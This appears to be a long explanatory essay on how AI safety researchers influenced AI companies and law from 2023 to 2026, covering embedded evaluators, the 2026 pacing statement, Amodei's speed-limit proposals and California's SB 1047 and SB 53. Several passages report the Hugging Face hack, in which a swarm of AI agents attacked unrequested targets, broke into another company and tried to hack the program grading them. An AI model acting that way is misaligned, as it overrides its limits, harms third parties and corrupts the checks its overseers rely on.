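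But assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacted Apollo's team, the assessors had to tell OpenAI before having a substantial conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo could not publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof. Apollo could still tell readers when OpenAI had refused to confirm something. OpenAI could remove confidential details from Apollo's reports, though not just because a finding was unfavourable.

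Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retract quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised. The published terms support both views. The limits on conversation matter because an employee who noticed a problem could describe it to an assessor only if they were on the approved list or told the company about the contact first.

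### Did researchers change the companies?

Researchers may have built safety into the companies' routines, or the companies may have absorbed the researchers' concerns while managers kept control of anything that affected the business. Safety teams, frameworks and risk reports fit both interpretations equally well, since a company would produce them whether it cared about safety or only wanted to look as if it did. Better evidence comes from cases in which safety required a sacrifice or somebody tried to overrule management.

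The extra safeguards on Opus 4 support the first reading, because Anthropic paid for them without proof that they were necessary. The company's routine work also supports it. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as hundreds of outsiders competing for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had succeeded, but it had published the goal in advance, so outsiders could have seen it fail.

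By the autumn of 2026, both leading American start-ups had also paused some of their work. Anthropic paused general releases and, according to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI reported that its new monitoring system, when run on records of the Hugging Face hack, raised the alarm at a point more than 30 hours before the breach. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI already knew what had happened, but it does show that the company was working on the fault that had embarrassed it.

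Events in the months before the hack support the second reading. According to the House Democrats, who cite the *New York Times*, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is correct, OpenAI's safety staff did their job and managers overruled them for commercial reasons. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause also supports this reading, as does the gap between Altman's promise to evaluators and the programme that followed. The October dismissals cannot be used as evidence for either reading while the facts are in dispute.

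Researchers have changed what companies test for, publish and filter. They have had much less success giving anyone outside management the power to stop a project. OpenAI's board is the only body known to have tried to overrule a chief executive at one of these companies, and its decision to remove Sam Altman lasted less than a week. The dispute did not directly test whether a board could stop a project, because the directors objected to Altman's lack of candour and not to a particular model. Anthropic's trust can appoint directors, but no public dispute has yet shown what those directors would do if the chief executive wanted to release a model they thought unsafe.

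Departures make a company's culture harder to judge. Suppose that 40 of the 100 researchers at one company are seriously worried about its work, and that 20 of the worried researchers leave. The worried share falls from 40 to 25 per cent. If all 20 join a competitor where 60 of 100 researchers were already worried, the share there rises from 60 to 67 per cent. An observer might conclude that the first company had reassured its staff and the second had alarmed its own, even though nobody had changed their mind.

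Something like this probably happened when Leike and Schulman moved to Anthropic. Their move may have strengthened safety work there and left OpenAI with fewer people inclined to object. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that more of OpenAI's senior safety staff left in 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Their reasons may have differed, but internal objections become a little less likely each time a worried researcher leaves.

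The public also hears more from people who leave unhappy than from those who stay and win an argument. If a safety researcher persuaded a manager to delay a release by a month, both would normally keep it confidential, whereas Leike's resignation was news around the world. The public record may therefore understate what researchers achieved inside companies. Companies could correct this by publishing a list of releases that their own tests delayed, changed or stopped, with dates and reasons.

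## Why did AI company employees ask in 2026 for the means to slow development?

By February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both loosened their safety frameworks because neither wanted to hold back while competitors carried on. Five months later, to address this problem, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help create a way to slow the whole industry, in case it was ever needed.

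### The statement

*Pacing the Frontier* is a short statement published on 28 July 2026. Its signatories write that the leading AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research. They say nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but they see "a real risk" that AI will become more capable faster than people learn to understand or control it. They therefore think society may need "the option to buy time". Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development so that safeguards can keep up, and the signatories say nobody yet has the tools to do this across the industry. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop those technical and governance tools.

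The 2023 pause letter asked laboratories to immediately stop training their strongest models, whereas the 2026 statement asked for tools to slow development and left open whether anyone should use them.

The list had 1,134 names on the day of publication, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it. The signatories included the heads of science at four competing companies: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Shengjia Zhao of Meta, and John Schulman, by then at the start-up Thinking Machines. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders also signed, as did the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. Google DeepMind's most senior signatory was its chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon.

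Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a first-evening count that compares signatures with employee numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's AI company was missing. These shares don't measure opinion among researchers, because the totals include lawyers and salespeople, and some who hadn't signed may not have heard of the statement. Senior people were much more likely to sign than the average employee.

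Unlike the employees who revolted over Project Maven, nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI had to defy an employer to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, because both companies endorsed it almost immediately. The statement is therefore better evidence that staff and managers shared a worry than that staff could make managers act on it.

Mowshowitz thinks the wording attracted so many people because it separates preparing to slow down from slowing down, avoids the word "pause" and does not describe the worst dangers. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagree among themselves. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who posts as viemccoy also signed, but wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping".

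### How the signatories described their role

Schulman said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate as automated research speeds up. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement had used the same idea when researchers were afraid of looking foolish, whereas in 2026 researchers were afraid of being overtaken. If the chief scientists of four competing companies learn that they all want the means to slow development, each has some reason to think an agreement is possible.

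Several signatories said the decision to slow down was not theirs to make. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes should decide the pace of progress, and that they could not do so if the public and policymakers didn't know how fast the companies were moving. To viemccoy, the statement was the first of its kind to make sense, because it asked the government for something the companies could not do by themselves. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be "negligent" to have no plan for one.

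The signatories' position modifies the division of moral labour. Douglas objected that scientists who say "society decides" need to be able to name the body that decides. The signatories admit that no such body exists for the pace of AI and accept a duty to help create one, but they would still leave it to others to decide when to slow development.

Schulman did not want to wait for officials and hoped the companies would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Christian Ryan, a foreign national at Anthropic, thought American support essential to the free world's liberties and to everyone's prosperity. The request is awkward in this respect, because most of the people affected have no vote in the country it addresses. Only 76 signatories had left comments when the list reached 1,171 names, so these opinions may not be typical.

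### Were the companies close to automating research?

The evidence came mostly from the companies. In June Anthropic had said that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its systems, and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as they had a few years earlier. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* also quoted the company's caveat, "We are not there yet". The amount of code is a poor measure of research, because an idea's value doesn't depend on how much code it takes. But in November Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven research, which makes the signatories' worry look better founded than it did in July.

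The employees could also point to obstacles to slowing down together. Competition law generally stops rival firms from agreeing to hold back their products, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust problems when he explained why coordination would be hard. Even under a lawful agreement, each company would need a way to check what the others were training.

### The security incidents of that summer

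The signatories do not mention any incident in the statement, but it came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July. OpenAI's agents also broke into at least one other company during that hack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the statement at the end of a series of events that began in April, when Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

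The idea of pacing predated the hack. On 4 June Anthropic had become the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, and when it endorsed the statement it cited its research on self-improving AI, published that month. But viemccoy wrote that "recent events" had shown the need for more work on alignment. Mowshowitz, who did not work at any of the companies, thought the request would have been right even without the hack, but the hack made him more open to slowing down immediately.

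The hack therefore probably brought the statement more signatures and attention without being the reason for it. The dates on which people signed would settle this. If hundreds signed before 21 July, they cannot have been responding to news of the hack, though some OpenAI staff may have known about it earlier.

### A race between two companies

An invented example shows why people might want to slow down and still not do it. Companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table shows A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

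| | A slows | A races | A races and pays a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B slows | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B races | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Without a penalty, A does better by racing whether B slows (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless or greedy, and promising to slow down does not help, because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

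Now suppose an inspector can verify who is racing, and any company that races loses 2. Slowing down is then the better choice whether B slows (3 against 2) or races (0 against −1), so both companies slow down and get 3 each. This outcome depends on both kinds of tool the signatories asked for, because the inspector needs technical means of detecting a race and some authority has to impose the penalty.

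Checking would be imperfect in practice. A racer gains 1 in this example, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught has to be more than 1 to deter it. If the penalty is 2, the inspector must catch racers more than half the time. A penalty of 5 would reduce that threshold to one in five, but a government might hesitate to ruin a company on uncertain evidence.

The penalty must also apply to every company. If it applies only to A, then A slows down while B races, and A gets 0 instead of the 1 it got when both raced. A would have good reason to oppose such a law even if it sincerely wanted a slower industry. An American law could have this problem because it might not reach companies in other countries. With more companies, the inspector also has more to watch, and a single company that escapes the penalty can make the rest regret slowing down.

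The example also includes only the companies' gains and losses. A slowdown might delay treatment for people who are ill now, and a race might harm people who own no shares in either company. Nobody knows the real payoffs, and a company that cares about safety, or wants a reputation for it, may not value slowing down alone at 0.

### Amodei's September plan

On 4 September, the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to coordinate, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought joint efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Eight days later, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement and said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must actually slow down.

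Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly helped to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face hack, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

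Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. In his view, studying alignment in the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers before 2018 had likewise said that nobody could design safeguards for machines that did not yet exist. Amodei argued that the machines now exist and misbehave in ways researchers can study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

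Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei wrote that some of the coordination in the second would need government support for legal reasons.

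Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that support came the same day. Musk, who had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis thought the direction was correct but said the details needed work. All three endorsed the direction, but none had yet agreed how much to slow down or who would check.

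The White House preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting the companies police themselves. By late October politicians were tiring of the warnings, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described the industry's leaders as a growing political liability.

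### The November proposals

On 30 November Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, the most specific of the five, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it to help develop the next one. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Amodei also suggested that the government have the power to block training or releases, because only a law could make every company comply.

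Anthropic adopted a weaker version of the speed limit for itself, a 14-day wait, and delayed the first stage of training its next model by about six weeks. Its share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning and investors may have liked the prospect of a law that bound competitors too. But it suggests that a short delay hurts a leading company less than the two-company example implies, in which slowing down alone gives the worst result.

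That same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each limit. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen observed that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expected the politics to change in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, though Trump had dismissed calls for regulation.

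### What would the companies measure?

Limits like these require a measure of capability, and two signatories of the July statement have begun to discuss one in public. Pachocki suggested using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would commit not to go below a certain loss until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He published OpenAI's figures since GPT-3.5, and on 4 December Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies rarely share such data, so this is a small example of the voluntary start that Schulman hoped for.

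Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a company could respect the limit and still produce a much more capable system. Pachocki had conceded this himself, and added that loss figures are hard to compare between companies.

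Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat on a limit on pre-training loss. A developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text worse and so appear weaker than it was. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would still welcome the limit as one part of a larger scheme. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, had warned in November that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice, and that politicians might adopt a flawed version if nobody worked out a good one first.

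### Objections from people who want to stop

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the July statement far too mild. Its signatories begin by saying that AI could create a better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of disaster was small or very large, the authorities would close it. Mowshowitz shared some of his frustration but thought a blunter text would have lost signatures.

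In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had already published a blunter call, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported on it. VandeHei and Allen report that by late 2026 some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted their companies to stop training new models.

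Amodei considers stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, rejects this on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing.

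Some of the disagreement is about how much delay a speed limit would produce. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's speed limit in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Four months is about a third of the shortest delay that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

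The result depends on a speculative model, and Amodei proposed the wait as one of five measures. But the result shows he still has to explain where most of the extra year or two would come from.

### Objections from people who want no slowdown

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, has been the plan's most prominent critic. In September he told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026) that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeal was just another bid for regulatory capture. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted companies to be liable for harm their products cause, with no system of official approval.

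Liability would work reasonably well when a court can trace the harm to a company and the company can afford to pay for it. It would deter less if the damage were as large as Amodei fears, since a bankrupt company cannot pay. A company would also be liable only for causing harm, not for racing, so one that expected to be lucky might race anyway.

Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture after the November essay. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluators, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that other businesses use. Amodei proposed rules for frontier companies, and a threshold high enough to exclude small models would address much of this objection. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter, so there would be pressure to lower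 the threshold.

Anthropic's delays partly meet Sacks's dare, though its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to impose. A company would ask for a law whether it was trying to escape the two-company trap or to burden its competitors, so the request does not reveal the motive. Karpf (2026), who regularly criticises essays by technology executives, wants the industry regulated but objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting the company that is winning the race set its pace. Writing for the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

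Opponents of a slowdown also argue that it would let China catch up. Amodei accepts that this limits his own plan, writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Lifland also sees the lead as short, and concludes that America should urgently seek a deal with China because it cannot gain enough time by itself. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether China would accept a deal and whether anyone could verify it. The July signatories had asked the US government to support work on verification, which researchers are better placed to address than whether China would accept.

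## Did researchers' warnings change laws and government policy?

By the time Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit, three American states had passed laws on frontier AI and several governments had set up institutes to test it. All of this came after the public warnings of 2023, but since then millions of voters had also started using chatbots, companies had hired lobbyists, and governments had begun to treat AI as a source of national power.

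A warning therefore did not necessarily influence a measure just because it came first. Evidence of influence includes officials citing the warning when they acted, researchers drafting or staffing the measure, and the measure changing after researchers intervened. A clause that changes to match a researcher's request is stronger evidence than a citation, because a minister can quote a scientist to justify a decision he has already made. The same test applies to researchers who oppose a law, since preventing a measure is also influence.

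### The Bletchley summit and the safety institutes

In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The week before the summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the extinction statement from that May in a speech about the risks. Sunak had also set up a taskforce to study advanced models. Bengio sat on its advisory board, and David Krueger, who had suggested the extinction statement's one-sentence format, helped plan its research. The taskforce became the UK AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced a similar institute the same week.

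The summit and the British institute therefore meet both the citation and staffing tests. But nobody can say how much professors influenced Sunak and how much executives did. He also wanted Britain to be a centre of the AI industry, and he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, days before they signed the same statement.

The institutes test models and advise governments, but they have no power to stop a release. In 2025, Britain's became the AI Security Institute and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which removed "safety" from both names. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a similar change in the international meetings, from safety and governance towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

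Researchers' testimony to legislatures is much harder to connect to any result. Bengio appeared before the US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 25 July 2023, according to Pillay and Booth (2024). About six weeks later, two senators who led the subcommittee published an outline for an AI law with a licensing body, but Congress did not pass such a law. Bengio also told a Canadian House of Commons committee that "nobody has a crystal ball", in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca. He said governments had a responsibility to invest in seeing "through this fog better" and to avoid the catastrophic cases. Canada's AI bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

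### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025. The latest, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, followed in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

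The report assesses evidence and leaves decisions to governments. It "does not make specific policy recommendations", according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). It also records where experts disagree. The first edition, for example, reported that experts were split over whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that some evidence supported each view. It separated harms with established evidence, such as scams, bias and invasions of privacy, from those with unclear but growing evidence, such as AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control.

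This makes Bengio an adviser in the report and an advocate elsewhere. Keeping the roles apart makes it easier for a government that distrusts his politics to use the report, and it is the opposite of the stealth advocacy that Pielke warned about. The separation cannot be perfect, because someone has to choose which risks get a chapter. The first edition also described an "evidence dilemma" in which measures adopted early might turn out to be useless, but waiting for proof might leave society unprepared. This gives a government a reason not to wait for certainty, though it falls short of a recommendation.

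Bengio was more direct when speaking for himself about the 2026 edition. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He did not expect treaties soon. The report most visibly influenced a law in California, through a bill that failed.

### What SB 1047 required

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) described the July version, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Their developers would have to test whether a model could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure,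 and could not release it if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". They would also have to report safety incidents, undergo annual audits, be able to shut a model down, and protect employees who raised concerns.

Researchers helped create California's SB 1047. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks ran, was one of the bill's sponsors, the term in California for groups outside the legislature that propose or help write a bill.

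In August 2024, Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), calling it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that companies would assess their own risks and would not need a licence or permission to train a model, and that large developers had already promised to take many of the same measures voluntarily.

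About 120 current and former employees of AI companies also backed the bill on 9 September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms. Those who worked at OpenAI were contradicting their employer, which opposed the bill, but OpenAI supported its staff who signed the pacing statement two years later.

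### The case against the bill

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose work on image recognition helped start the deep-learning boom, was the most influential academic opponent of SB 1047. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) said she supported AI legislation in general, but her first objection to the bill was that it would hold developers liable for misuse of their models, though no developer can predict every use. This argument resembles the division of moral labour, because it moves responsibility from the maker to the user. But the bill did not require developers to foresee everything. Wiener said the attorney general could sue only if a developer had skipped its safety evaluation or precautions and a catastrophe followed.

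Li also feared that programmers would hesitate to build on an open model if its developer might switch it off. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the shutdown rule did not cover open models that had left the developer's control. He was right about the bill's text, but a developer that could be sued over what strangers did with its model might still decide not to release it openly, and university researchers depend on such releases. Li conceded that universities' own models cost too little to fall under the bill, but worried that they would be covered if public funding grew.

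Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun both opposed SB 1047. Ng wanted to regulate harmful uses, such as fake pornography made without the subject's consent, rather than the models themselves. An advantage of their approach is that courts can recognise a harmful use. But it offers little protection against a disaster that happens before anyone can sue, which is the kind the bill was meant to prevent.

Two Democratic members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), made a more scientific case against the bill. They wrote that the standards and tests it relied on were "significantly underdeveloped", and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions. Like the bill's supporters, they drew on researchers' work, citing congressional testimony by Emily Bender, a paper co-written by the computer scientist Deborah Raji, and a statistical study that questioned whether language models gain new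 abilities suddenly.

The professors responded poorly to the objection that the risks were science fiction. They wrote that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them, but a company has to pay for tests and lawyers even if the danger is imaginary. Their better argument was that the timing was uncertain and some catastrophes might come within years. They disagreed with Lofgren and Eshoo mainly about whether a government should act before it has reliable tests, much as Szilard and Fermi had disagreed about precautions in 1939.

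### Amendments and the veto

Wiener changed the bill substantially in August. He dropped the planned state agency and the threat of perjury charges for false safety statements, and he limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. In June, Amodei had called the bill premature, but after the changes he wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. This counts as influence, though it came from a company negotiating over its own regulation. Ng had also talked to Wiener, but he told Goldman that the changes up to July did not address his concerns.

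The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science".

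In his veto message, the governor cited the US AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national security risks, as an example of such work. Researchers' warnings had helped create institutes like it, and many of the same researchers had wanted the bill he vetoed.

Newsom did not name any researcher in his veto message, though his complaints about the size threshold and the harm to innovation resemble Li's. Politicians' actions are better evidence of whether Li and the other opponents caused the veto. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had asked Newsom to veto the bill, and that Representative Nancy Pelosi, who also opposed it, had sided with Li. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California named Li as one of three experts who would help design the state's rules, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible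 AI* (2024).

But Newsom was also under pressure from people with much more money. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. Investors, OpenAI and senior Democrats all opposed the bill, and any one of them might have been enough to persuade him to veto it. Opponents could also quote Li, a respected scientist, which probably made a veto easier to defend.

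The governor vetoed SB 1047 despite reported public support. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* quotes a press release in which the bill's sponsors reported that 77 per cent of California voters supported it. Campaigners' polls often overstate support for their cause, but even a much smaller majority would have disagreed with the governor.

### How SB 53 came out of the veto

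The three experts, Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group that published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The group did not argue for or against any bill. It took its account of AI's capabilities and risks directly from the first International AI Safety Report. Bengio was one of the draft's reviewers, and Raji, whose work Lofgren and Eshoo had cited against SB 1047, was in the writing group.

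Bommasani and colleagues' main contribution was to widen the meaning of "evidence". Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, which could have meant waiting until AI caused measurable harm. They said that evidence also includes simulations, comparisons with earlier technologies and scientific predictions, such as the prediction that a nuclear weapon would do harm, which doesn't depend on seeing one explode. They used the history of tobacco to show what can happen when companies hold the important data and suppress independent research. They also reported, based partly on AI companies' own test results, that evidence of weapons and loss-of-control risks had grown since their draft that March.

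They called their approach "trust but verify". They said the state should protect whistleblowers, collect incident reports, make it safe for outsiders to test models, and require companies to publish information. These measures would also produce some of the evidence that both sides had complained was missing.

In January 2025, Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, which mainly covered whistleblowers and CalCompute, a plan for publicly owned computing power. He added disclosure requirements in July, after the report came out. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) also credited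 the report. Few AI laws anywhere have such clear evidence of researchers' influence, since officials cited the researchers and the bill's text changed to match what they had proposed.

SB 53 gave the researchers who had wanted SB 1047 only part of that bill. It kept CalCompute, along with the incident reports, whistleblower protections and duty to publish safety plans that help reveal danger. The state would have been able to act on that danger under provisions that SB 53 dropped, which were the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the shutdown rule and the annual audits.

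SB 53 could also miss a small, specialised and dangerous model as easily as SB 1047 could have, which was one of Newsom's reasons for vetoing the earlier bill. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take a chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second about 3,200 years. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom's change of mind is therefore easier to explain by the new law's lighter duties and the support of experts he had chosen than by any fix for this weakness.

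### The three state laws

New York and Illinois followed California closely. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but said it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how amendments in March 2026 aligned the act with California's SB 53. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets out its terms.

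| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
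| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation and an anonymous internal channel | No specific protection | Protection from retaliation and an anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Researchers at the companies had invented these frameworks as voluntary rules, so the laws turned a norm into a legal duty. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 requires what major companies already said they were doing. The change matters most if a company is tempted to break its commitments, because the state can now fine it.

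But a company can still rewrite its framework. In New York and Illinois, it has to publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Such a rule would have allowed Anthropic to withdraw its promise to pause, provided it explained why, as it did. The fines are also small for such large companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. According to Mondaq, an earlier version of the New York bill had fines ten times as high, of $10 million and $30 million.

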